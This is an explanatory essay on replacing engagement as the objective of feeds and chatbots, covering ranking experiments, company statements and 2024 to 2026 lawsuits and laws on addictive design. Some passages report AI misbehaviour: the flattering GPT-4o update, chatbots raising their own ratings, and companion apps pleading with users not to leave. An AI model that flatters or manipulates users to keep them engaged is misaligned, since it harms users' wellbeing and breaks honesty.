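A chatbot that serves a group has to satisfy people who disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built for small groups in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one with the best combined ranking. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

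Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Like a feed, the mediator predicted people's reactions, but it had to do so for everyone in the group. Suppose five neighbours are discussing a charge for driving into the city centre. A statement that flatters the two drivers will rank badly with the three cyclists, so the system is more likely to choose one that all five can accept.

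A statement that everyone accepts could still be vague or wrong. The members also wrote to the mediator rather than to one another, so nobody had to answer another member's objection directly. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle and colleagues, 2023), people discussed gun control with each other in online chats while an AI assistant suggested more considerate ways of phrasing their messages. Users could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. People reported better conversations and became more willing to respect the other side's right to its view, but their opinions on gun policy didn't change.

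## Attempts to replace engagement as the objective, 2015 to 2026

The AI mediator in the British discussion groups picked the statement the whole group was likely to rank highest, regardless of how long anyone kept reading. Companies that run feeds have also looked for better objectives than engagement. YouTube began demoting tabloid-style videos in 2015, after noticing them on people's homepages. Since then, platforms and researchers have tried asking viewers what they thought of a video, rating the quality of items, rewarding posts that appeal to opposing groups, and letting users say what they want to see.

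In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of attempts to replace engagement as the objective. They drew on public evidence, including leaked Facebook documents, and a one-day workshop of 18 people from large platforms, universities and an institute. They point out that "maximising" something can mean making it a goal for the whole company, a team's target over 6 to 12 months, the metric that decides whether a change launches, or a term in the ranking formula. A company can therefore add survey answers to its formula and still launch the new formula only if people visit more often.

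### Why engagement stays in the formula

Platforms find it hard to give up ranking by predicted engagement because it brings people back. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept one group on a chronological feed from 2016, and these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to a 2022 paper. Several platforms reported that such losses lasted for months or years. The losses can't all be attributed to removing predicted engagement, because the ranked feeds in these comparisons also used quality scores and other adjustments.

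A company that wanted to maximise well-being instead of engagement would struggle to measure its progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 survey answers in each group, and an effect of 0.01 requires about 157,000. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

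### Rating the quality of items

A platform can score quality without asking viewers. At YouTube, human evaluators answer set questions about a video, such as whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise the subject needs and what reputation the speaker has. Doctors help with medical videos. A model trained on these judgements then scores every video on the site. The recommender promotes authoritative videos on news and information, and demotes "borderline" ones, which come close to breaking the rules. YouTube says that after this demotion began in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

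Adding quality terms usually lowers engagement at first, as it did in the long tests at Facebook and YouTube. At Facebook even the initial drop was small, since users whose feeds had the quality terms removed saw only about 0.4% more posts in the first month. Participants at the workshop generally believed that many quality scores raise retention in the long run, but most of the public evidence comes from these two cases.

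Many participants had also found that engaging posts tend to be of lower quality. Between 60% and 80% of the 20 most-viewed posts and links in Facebook's reports for 2021 and 2022 failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or had copied the content. Such lists can mislead, though, if the feed ranks posts by predicted engagement plus quality, because a poor post then reaches many people only when it is unusually engaging. Among the posts people see, poor ones will tend to be more engaging than good ones, even if quality and engagement are unrelated in the full pool.

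Someone also has to decide what counts as quality, and a model will repeat the evaluators' mistakes across billions of videos. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that YouTube was using the metric to help decide search results, advertising and creators' pay before it had settled how the metric should work.

### Predicting what viewers would answer

Surveys let viewers judge the content themselves. YouTube's "valued watchtime" relies on a model that predicts viewers' ratings, and YouTube checks those predictions against survey answers withheld from the model's training data. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already surveying users about individual items.

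The predictions are weak but still useful, because a feed chooses from a large pool. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a video with an above-average prediction has only a 56% chance of an above-average rating. The 1% of videos with the highest predictions, however, would have actual ratings about half a standard deviation above average, which is a useful improvement across thousands of recommendations.

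The wording of survey questions also matters. People rarely give anything but a four or five on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question that suits its purposes. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation, which gave it a more acceptable reason to demote posts that those measures flagged.

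In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention, although several platforms had told them it could. Meta has since published two tests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people, straight after a video, how well it matches their interests. A small model predicts the answer from the main ranking model's predictions and some extra data. When it predicts a match, it is right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the rules Meta used before.

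Meta tested the new ranking on over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure. The result is good evidence that improving survey ratings needn't reduce engagement, at least when the question is about users' interests, which can include videos they would rather not spend their time on.

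The second test moved the survey closer to the company's own goal. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and found that this question predicted next-day visits better than asking about interests or whether a video was worth the viewer's time. They then trained a model to estimate p, the chance of a positive answer, and adjusted each video's ranking score:

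- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus
- if p is below 0.38, subtract a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p
- otherwise, change nothing

In a 14-day trial, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or three extra visits in every 10,000. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%, so users seem to have seen fewer videos they disliked. But the survey provides little evidence about whether returning is good for them, since a user who wishes he could stop could still truthfully answer that he was very likely to come back.

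### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours items that appeal to groups that usually disagree. Suppose 90% of drivers and 10% of cyclists like a post mocking cyclists, while 45% of each group like a post about a dangerous junction. If the groups are the same size, 50% of readers like the mocking post and 45% like the junction post, so a formula that counts likes ranks the mocking post first. A simple bridging formula could score each post by the percentage of likes in the group that likes it less, which ranks the junction post first, with 45% against 10%.

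Internal research at Facebook in 2020 found that comments that drew a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those that drew only one side. Twitter used this idea to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts. Its researchers found in 2022 that notes supported by people on both sides of the main divide were rated more helpful and did more to correct false beliefs.

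The formula has to use the division that matters for the issue, and in a debate about charging people to drive into the city, that may not be left against right. It can also favour a vague appeal for everyone to be careful on the roads over an accurate report that drivers don't want to hear.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* ran its five ranking systems, including bridging, for six months around the 2024 US election. Across all five, hostility towards the other party fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably doesn't explain the result. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

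The ranking system closest to the drivers-and-cyclists example replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. It had no significant effect on polarisation when tested alone. Two other systems did reduce polarisation significantly. One promoted qualities such as compassion and reasoning while demoting insults and outrage (−0.042 standard deviations), and the other added posts from reliable news sources (−0.044). All five estimates were reductions, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

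Together, the five systems cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X, so X's existing ranking evidently wasn't maximising active time. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly users who were shown extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, even for the system that added news.

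### Letting users say what they want

Controls such as "show less" let users correct a feed. They can reveal preferences that likes miss. Meta says, for example, that some Facebook users like a post and then ask for less of the same. But on most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any control other than following accounts. Defaults have a far greater effect. An internal Meta document from 2021 found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

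Rare signals can still help if a model learns from them. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook predicted which posts a user would dismiss and used the prediction in ranking. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Ranking by what people ask for can have its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of tweets that users said they wanted, and it showed them less from their political opponents.

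Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to make stating preferences less work with Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. A user might ask for more science facts and fewer video games, and Compass turns each request into a short description that it compares with upcoming videos. If the match is unclear, it asks the user while the video plays. If a user watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest avoiding gaming clips.

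Compass removes videos that a user wants to avoid. If fewer than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match something she asked for, it opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and watches and likes them on her behalf. YouTube's recommender then learns from these views and likes as if they were her own. When that isn't enough, Compass puts matching videos straight into the feed.

In a ten-day test with 15 people, eight used Compass and seven used a version that required them to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed.

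| Average per person | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "see more" request | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

One person with the manual version forgot it existed. The gaps are statistically significant even with 15 people, but the participants were mostly young, came through personal contacts and used the system for at most five half-hour sessions. Compass also raised the share of matching videos directly by inserting 107 of them. Its users felt more in control of their feeds, but their higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent could easily be due to chance. The study is a promising demonstration that people will refine their preferences if a feed prompts them at the right moment, but it can't show whether they would still respond after a year.

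### Comparing changes in a simulation

Trials on individuals can't show how a change would reorganise a whole public debate. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate this from five years of Italian Twitter data. Their model predicts how often each user retweets each "leader", meaning a politician, party or news outlet:

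retweets = posts seen × share from that leader × chance of retweeting one

Someone who sees 1,000 posts, 3% of them from one newspaper, and retweets 5% of the newspaper's posts will retweet it 1.5 times. A chronological feed changes the share of posts that comes from each leader. Accuracy prompts, and videos that warn people about manipulative techniques, change the chance of retweeting an unreliable source. The researchers took the sizes of the prompt and video effects from earlier experiments. They also designed a ranking that gave less weight to users with similar tastes and to how often leaders post.

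| Change, applied to everyone | Monthly retweets per user | Diversity of attention | Segregation of audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning videos | −1.6 | −0.001 | No clear change |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.0002 | No clear change |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| Redesigned ranking | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

Diversity here is the fraction of leaders who effectively share a user's attention. With 75 to 90 leaders in the data each month, a rise of 0.012 means about one more leader per user. Segregation is higher when leaders fall into clusters with separate audiences. The chronological feed improved both measures the most. The redesigned ranking raised engagement but improved diversity and segregation only about a tenth as much.

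The comparison isn't entirely fair to the prompts and videos, because they affect only unreliable sources and were never meant to mix audiences. The model also assumes that people with a chronological feed see as many posts as before, but people spent about a fifth less time on Facebook when they lost the ranked feed, so the real drop in engagement would probably be larger. Simulated users can't start retweeting a new leader, and leaders don't change what they post, so the model leaves out the slow effects through which X's ranking seems to have changed people's politics. Pisani and colleagues suggest using the model to screen designs before field trials, which seems about right.

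### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," the company wrote. It also confirmed that it tracks return visits.

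In its August post, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said it was building tools to detect them. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and promised that ChatGPT would help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than answer them. The goal of 5% more daily users that followed in October was consistent with the post, which had never rejected return visits as a measure, but only that measure had a numerical target.

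The later documents put more emphasis on agency. In March 2026 OpenAI said it wants models to follow applicable instructions, even where some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, makes human agency one of five values behind its guidance on model behaviour. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

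Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people return because Claude does them good. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, a programmer who asks for working code may not want a lesson in writing it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

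The main difference is how each company could tell whether it had succeeded. OpenAI can count return visits, though that measure has the weakness the GPT-4o update exposed. Anthropic's standard, what a person would endorse on reflection, is closer to what matters, but usage logs don't record it.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test how a chatbot behaves. They can ask ChatGPT a hundred times whether to end a relationship and count how often it gives a verdict, or say goodbye to it, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. They can't see which rewards a company used to train the model or whether it launched a version because more people came back to it. Journalists made the 5% goal public.

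The situation is similar for feeds. Browser extensions let researchers test their own rankings without a platform's permission, but nobody outside Meta can rerun its survey experiments. Models like the Italian one need platform data, and Pisani and colleagues note that platforms have made this data harder for researchers to get.

### Gaming surveys and thumbs

When platforms optimise for users' stated opinions instead of clicks, people have a reason to manipulate those opinions. In December 2018, many viewers pressed dislike on YouTube's own review of the year to protest against its policies for creators. Bergen and Shaw report that viewers also submit hostile survey answers in coordinated campaigns. On other platforms, users report or block accounts to reduce their reach. Some companies respond by capping how much such signals count, or by giving each user a trust score.

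Random surveys are harder to manipulate than buttons. If a platform surveys one view in 1,000, a group of 500 people trying to suppress a video can press dislike 500 times but will most likely receive no surveys. Random sampling doesn't help when a video's viewers sincerely love it. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, found over 30 times as many likes as dislikes on recent videos from a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. YouTube accepts that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming the Earth is flat, and for such subjects the evaluators' judgements overrule viewers' ratings.

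A chatbot can raise its own ratings because it writes the replies that people rate. This can happen without trolls or loyal fans skewing the ratings, so scoring raters for trustworthiness would not reveal a problem. The people who preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests were presumably honest about what they liked.

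## Courts and legislators turn from content to design, 2024 to 2026

Meta and YouTube decided for themselves how far surveys and quality scores would change their feeds. Courts and legislators have since tried to force changes on them. Most of these attempts target features that keep people using an app, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, rather than the posts themselves. In the United States, this is largely because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996.

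Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. If a man lies about his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Facebook. The same law obstructs a mother who blames Instagram for showing her daughter posts about extreme dieting, because other users wrote the posts. But Meta designed the notifications that kept bringing her daughter back to the app. Lawyers for young users have therefore sued the companies over the design of their products. ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) calls this a key manoeuvre for getting around Section 230.

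### The Los Angeles verdict

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the first of thousands of such lawsuits by individuals. It was a bellwether trial, a test case that helps both sides judge what the remaining cases are worth. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had addicted her to Instagram and YouTube, and that the addiction had worsened her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial.

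Meta and YouTube replied that her problems came mainly from troubles offline, including divorce and verbal abuse in her family and difficulties at school. YouTube also argued that it is a streaming service and not social media, according to Fortune's *YouTube appeals social media addiction verdict* (2026).

On 25 March, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent. It decided that they knew or should have known their apps were dangerous for minors, and had failed to give adequate warning. The vote was 10 to 2, and California requires nine votes in a civil case. *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health* (Yuan, 2026) reports that the jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta paying 70% of each. Her lawyers said that evidence of what the companies knew about the risks had swayed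 the jury.

The jury had to find only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. A substantial factor need not be the largest, so jurors could believe that her family had hurt her more and still decide in her favour. Because the verdict concerns one woman, it is weak evidence of how often these features harm people. The experiments with phones and feeds are better evidence of that.

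Meta's share of the award was $4.2 million, about 11 minutes of the company's revenue. The other lawsuits pose a larger financial risk. If 3,000 of them ended in awards of $6 million each, the total would be $18 billion.

### The appeals so far

Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied both companies' requests for a new trial on 9 June. She rejected their argument that Section 230 shields them from the claims, according to Insurance Journal (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that YouTube's features would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction, regardless of the particular content". Both companies said they would appeal. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the ABA Journal that they had some strong grounds for appeal and that higher courts might reduce or overturn the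 verdicts.

Meta and TikTok had already asked a higher court to stop thousands of related federal lawsuits. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports that on 10 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed their appeals as premature. The court didn't decide whether Section 230 covers design claims. The companies can't appeal on that point until the cases end, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a digital rights group that had supported the plaintiffs.

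A second Los Angeles trial could have shown whether another jury would accept the design argument. The plaintiffs were two teenagers who blamed social media for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on 2 November that Snap had also settled. These settlements are weak evidence of the strength of the claims, because a company may settle a case it expects to win if a loss would raise the cost of settling all the others.

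### New Mexico's order

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children. The state had used undercover investigators to show that adults preyed on children through Meta's platforms, so its case focused less on engagement than K.G.M.'s did. But the jury also found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health.

In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million to fund a programme to address the state's youth mental health crisis, according to *New Mexico AG claims 'victory'* (Lopez, 2026). The judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. The comparison fits the public nuisance claim he was deciding, because such claims concern harm to a community and how to remedy it.

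The judge also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. That averages three hours a day, but would also allow six hours a day on Instagram for half the month. None of the measures described in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) would change how Meta ranks posts. Meta has no deadline for introducing them and said it would appeal. Age checks are another obstacle, because federal privacy law prevents the court from making Meta collect personal data from children under 13 to verify their age.

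### The states' settlement with Meta

A larger case against Meta opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Twenty-nine states had sued in 2023, and four of them went to trial first. The states accused Meta of designing features that cause compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of publicly promoting it when few teenagers used it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

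The trial ended in its second week, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle with 47 states. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), so the full payment would equal about three days of that revenue each year. Meta didn't admit wrongdoing, and the judge approved the agreement within hours. Individuals and school districts can still bring their own claims (JURIST, 2026, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*).

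The agreement limits users aged 13 to 17 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and blocks both apps for them from midnight to 6am, unless a parent lifts the restrictions. It also silences their notifications at night and during school hours. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must appoint an independent auditor and offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised.

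Under the agreement, the time limit applies automatically, but a teenager who wants a chronological feed has to choose it. GBH's *Meta settlement brings Mass. up to $516M, new limits for teens* (2026) describes prompts that will show teenagers how to turn off autoplay and personalisation. Probably few will turn them off, because most people leave default settings alone, as Meta found with like counts.

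Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes of total use. These pauses should reach many more people than "Take a Break" did. Meinhardt and colleagues' experiment with pop-ups suggests that many teenagers will stop scrolling when interrupted, at least for a while.

The two-hour daily limit removes some of Meta's incentive to hold attention, but only for heavy users. Once a user reaches the limit, Meta gains nothing more that day from making the feed harder to leave. If someone uses Instagram for only 40 minutes a day, Meta could still gain up to 80 more by ranking their feed for watch time.

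Rubinowitz, a critic quoted by Techopedia, complains that the states had demanded an end to infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithms trained on children's data, and calls the payment a toll for continuing to run the same machine. Rubinowitz is broadly right about the ranking system but undervalues the automatic limits. If a teenager would otherwise have spent four hours a day on Instagram, halving that time may help her more than a better ranking formula would.

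About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar time limits, night blocks and age checks, and also paying the states. Ortutay and Chan report that the two companies would split a matching $5.3 billion, while Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, says each would pay that much. If both join, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour. The condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to rivals with no limit. It also addresses a weakness of rules that bind only one company, since a teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

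### Is a design claim really about speech?

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that design can't be separated from content. In its example, nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that kept the same scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications but showed only videos of paint drying, so the harm must depend on the content. Goldman similarly considers the line between design and publishing "illusory", because social media consists of other people's posts and decisions about how to present them are editorial.

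The example proves that design needs content to have an effect, but design could still affect how long people watch. Suppose a boy watches paint drying for one minute whether or not autoplay is on, but watches football clips for 40 minutes with autoplay off and 60 minutes with it on. The clips explain most of his viewing, but the company could cut that by 20 minutes by turning autoplay off, without removing or demoting any clips.

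Recommendation is harder to separate from content in this way. If the company changes its ranking formula, the boy sees different videos, so a court that holds it liable for the old formula is in effect penalising it for the videos it showed him. Techdirt also warns that the design argument will apply far beyond Meta, because every search engine and forum has to order its results or posts. A small forum may be unable to afford a trial even if it would win.

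Platforms' second defence is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to allow or remove are protected expression. It left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is also protected.

The two defences are in tension, since one treats a feed as other people's speech and the other treats it as the platform's own. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on this tension when it ruled against TikTok in August 2024. *Anderson v. TikTok* concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended a video of a "blackout challenge". The court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect them, because it covers only what other people say.

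### California's law on addictive feeds

A Californian judge took the opposite view of recommendations in August 2026, but the platforms lost again. The case was about SB 976, a 2024 state law that bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. The law defines such a feed as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user, such as past behaviour. The law also limits minors to an hour a day on their feeds by default. Platforms must start assessing users' ages by 2027.

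Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked Judge Edward Davila to block key parts of the law while their challenge continued, and he refused on 5 August. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains his reasoning. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of what users seem to be interested in. On his reasoning, a platform that bans posts encouraging self-harm is making a value judgement, which the First Amendment protects, but one that shows someone cat videos is only predicting that she will watch them and isn't expressing an opinion about cats.

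This is a fairly good description of a feed that ranks purely by predicted watch time. It fits real feeds less well, because their formulas also include the company's own judgements, such as Facebook's points for comments and YouTube's demotion of borderline videos. A platform could try to strengthen its free speech claim by adding more such judgements, which might also improve the feed. Davila's decision isn't a final ruling on the law, and higher courts may disagree with him.

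The US measures differ most in what they do about personalisation:

| | New Mexico order | States' settlement | SB 976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for minors | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day | 1 hour a day |
| Who can lift the limit | Not reported | A parent | A parent |
| Personalised feed | No change reported | On, but teenagers can choose a chronological one | Off, unless a parent consents |
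| Status | Meta said it would appeal | Approved by the judge | Challenge continues |

Some terms of the settlement go further than a law could. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the part of SB 976 that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because it restricted a particular kind of speech. Meta has now agreed to hide like counts from teenagers unless a parent decides otherwise. Calvert reports a general complaint from critics that the states obtained by settlement what "the government could never legislate". A company can give up rights in a settlement that it could defend in court, but Meta did so while facing a claim that it estimated could reach $1.4 trillion.

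Legislators elsewhere are considering similar rules. In August the Massachusetts House and Senate were negotiating over rival bills. The House bill would ban children under 14 from social media and keep addictive feeds from users aged 14 and 15. The Senate bill has no ban but would turn off addictive feeds and autoplay by default for all minors. In Congress, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal are sponsoring the Kids Online Safety Act, which includes protections like those plaintiffs have sought in court.

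### Europe's approach

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' health. A regulator can therefore ask whether a company studied the effects of autoplay and did enough about them, without proving that autoplay harmed a particular child. EU regulators also don't have to frame their cases to avoid Section 230, which is a US law.

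In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender. The last of these would change how TikTok ranks content, whereas Meta's settlement leaves Meta's ranking as the default.

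TikTok disputes the European Commission's preliminary findings against it and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also issued preliminary findings against Meta.

The European Commission has since proposed two further laws, the KIDS Act in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend both proposals, and neither will bind platforms until these institutions agree on a text.

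### Rules for chatbots

The US cases and the findings against TikTok concern features that work much the same way for every user. A companion chatbot has no feed to switch off, and a single sentence may keep someone talking. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

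An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for encouraging engagement, but legislators removed that part. The law therefore doesn't directly address the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps making when users said goodbye, and a chatbot can still make them after telling the user that it is an AI.

China's rules on human-like AI services come closer to regulating the objective. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator proposed banning companies from designing such services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or making them dependent. It also proposed requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and requiring emotional companions to offer an easy way to leave and to stop when the user asks. The final rules took effect in July 2026.

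An inspector can check the rule about leaving by saying goodbye to a companion chatbot and reading its reply. The rule about goals is harder to enforce, because a company that uses A/B tests on retention to choose between versions of a chatbot can end up with one that makes users dependent, even if nobody there chose that as a goal.
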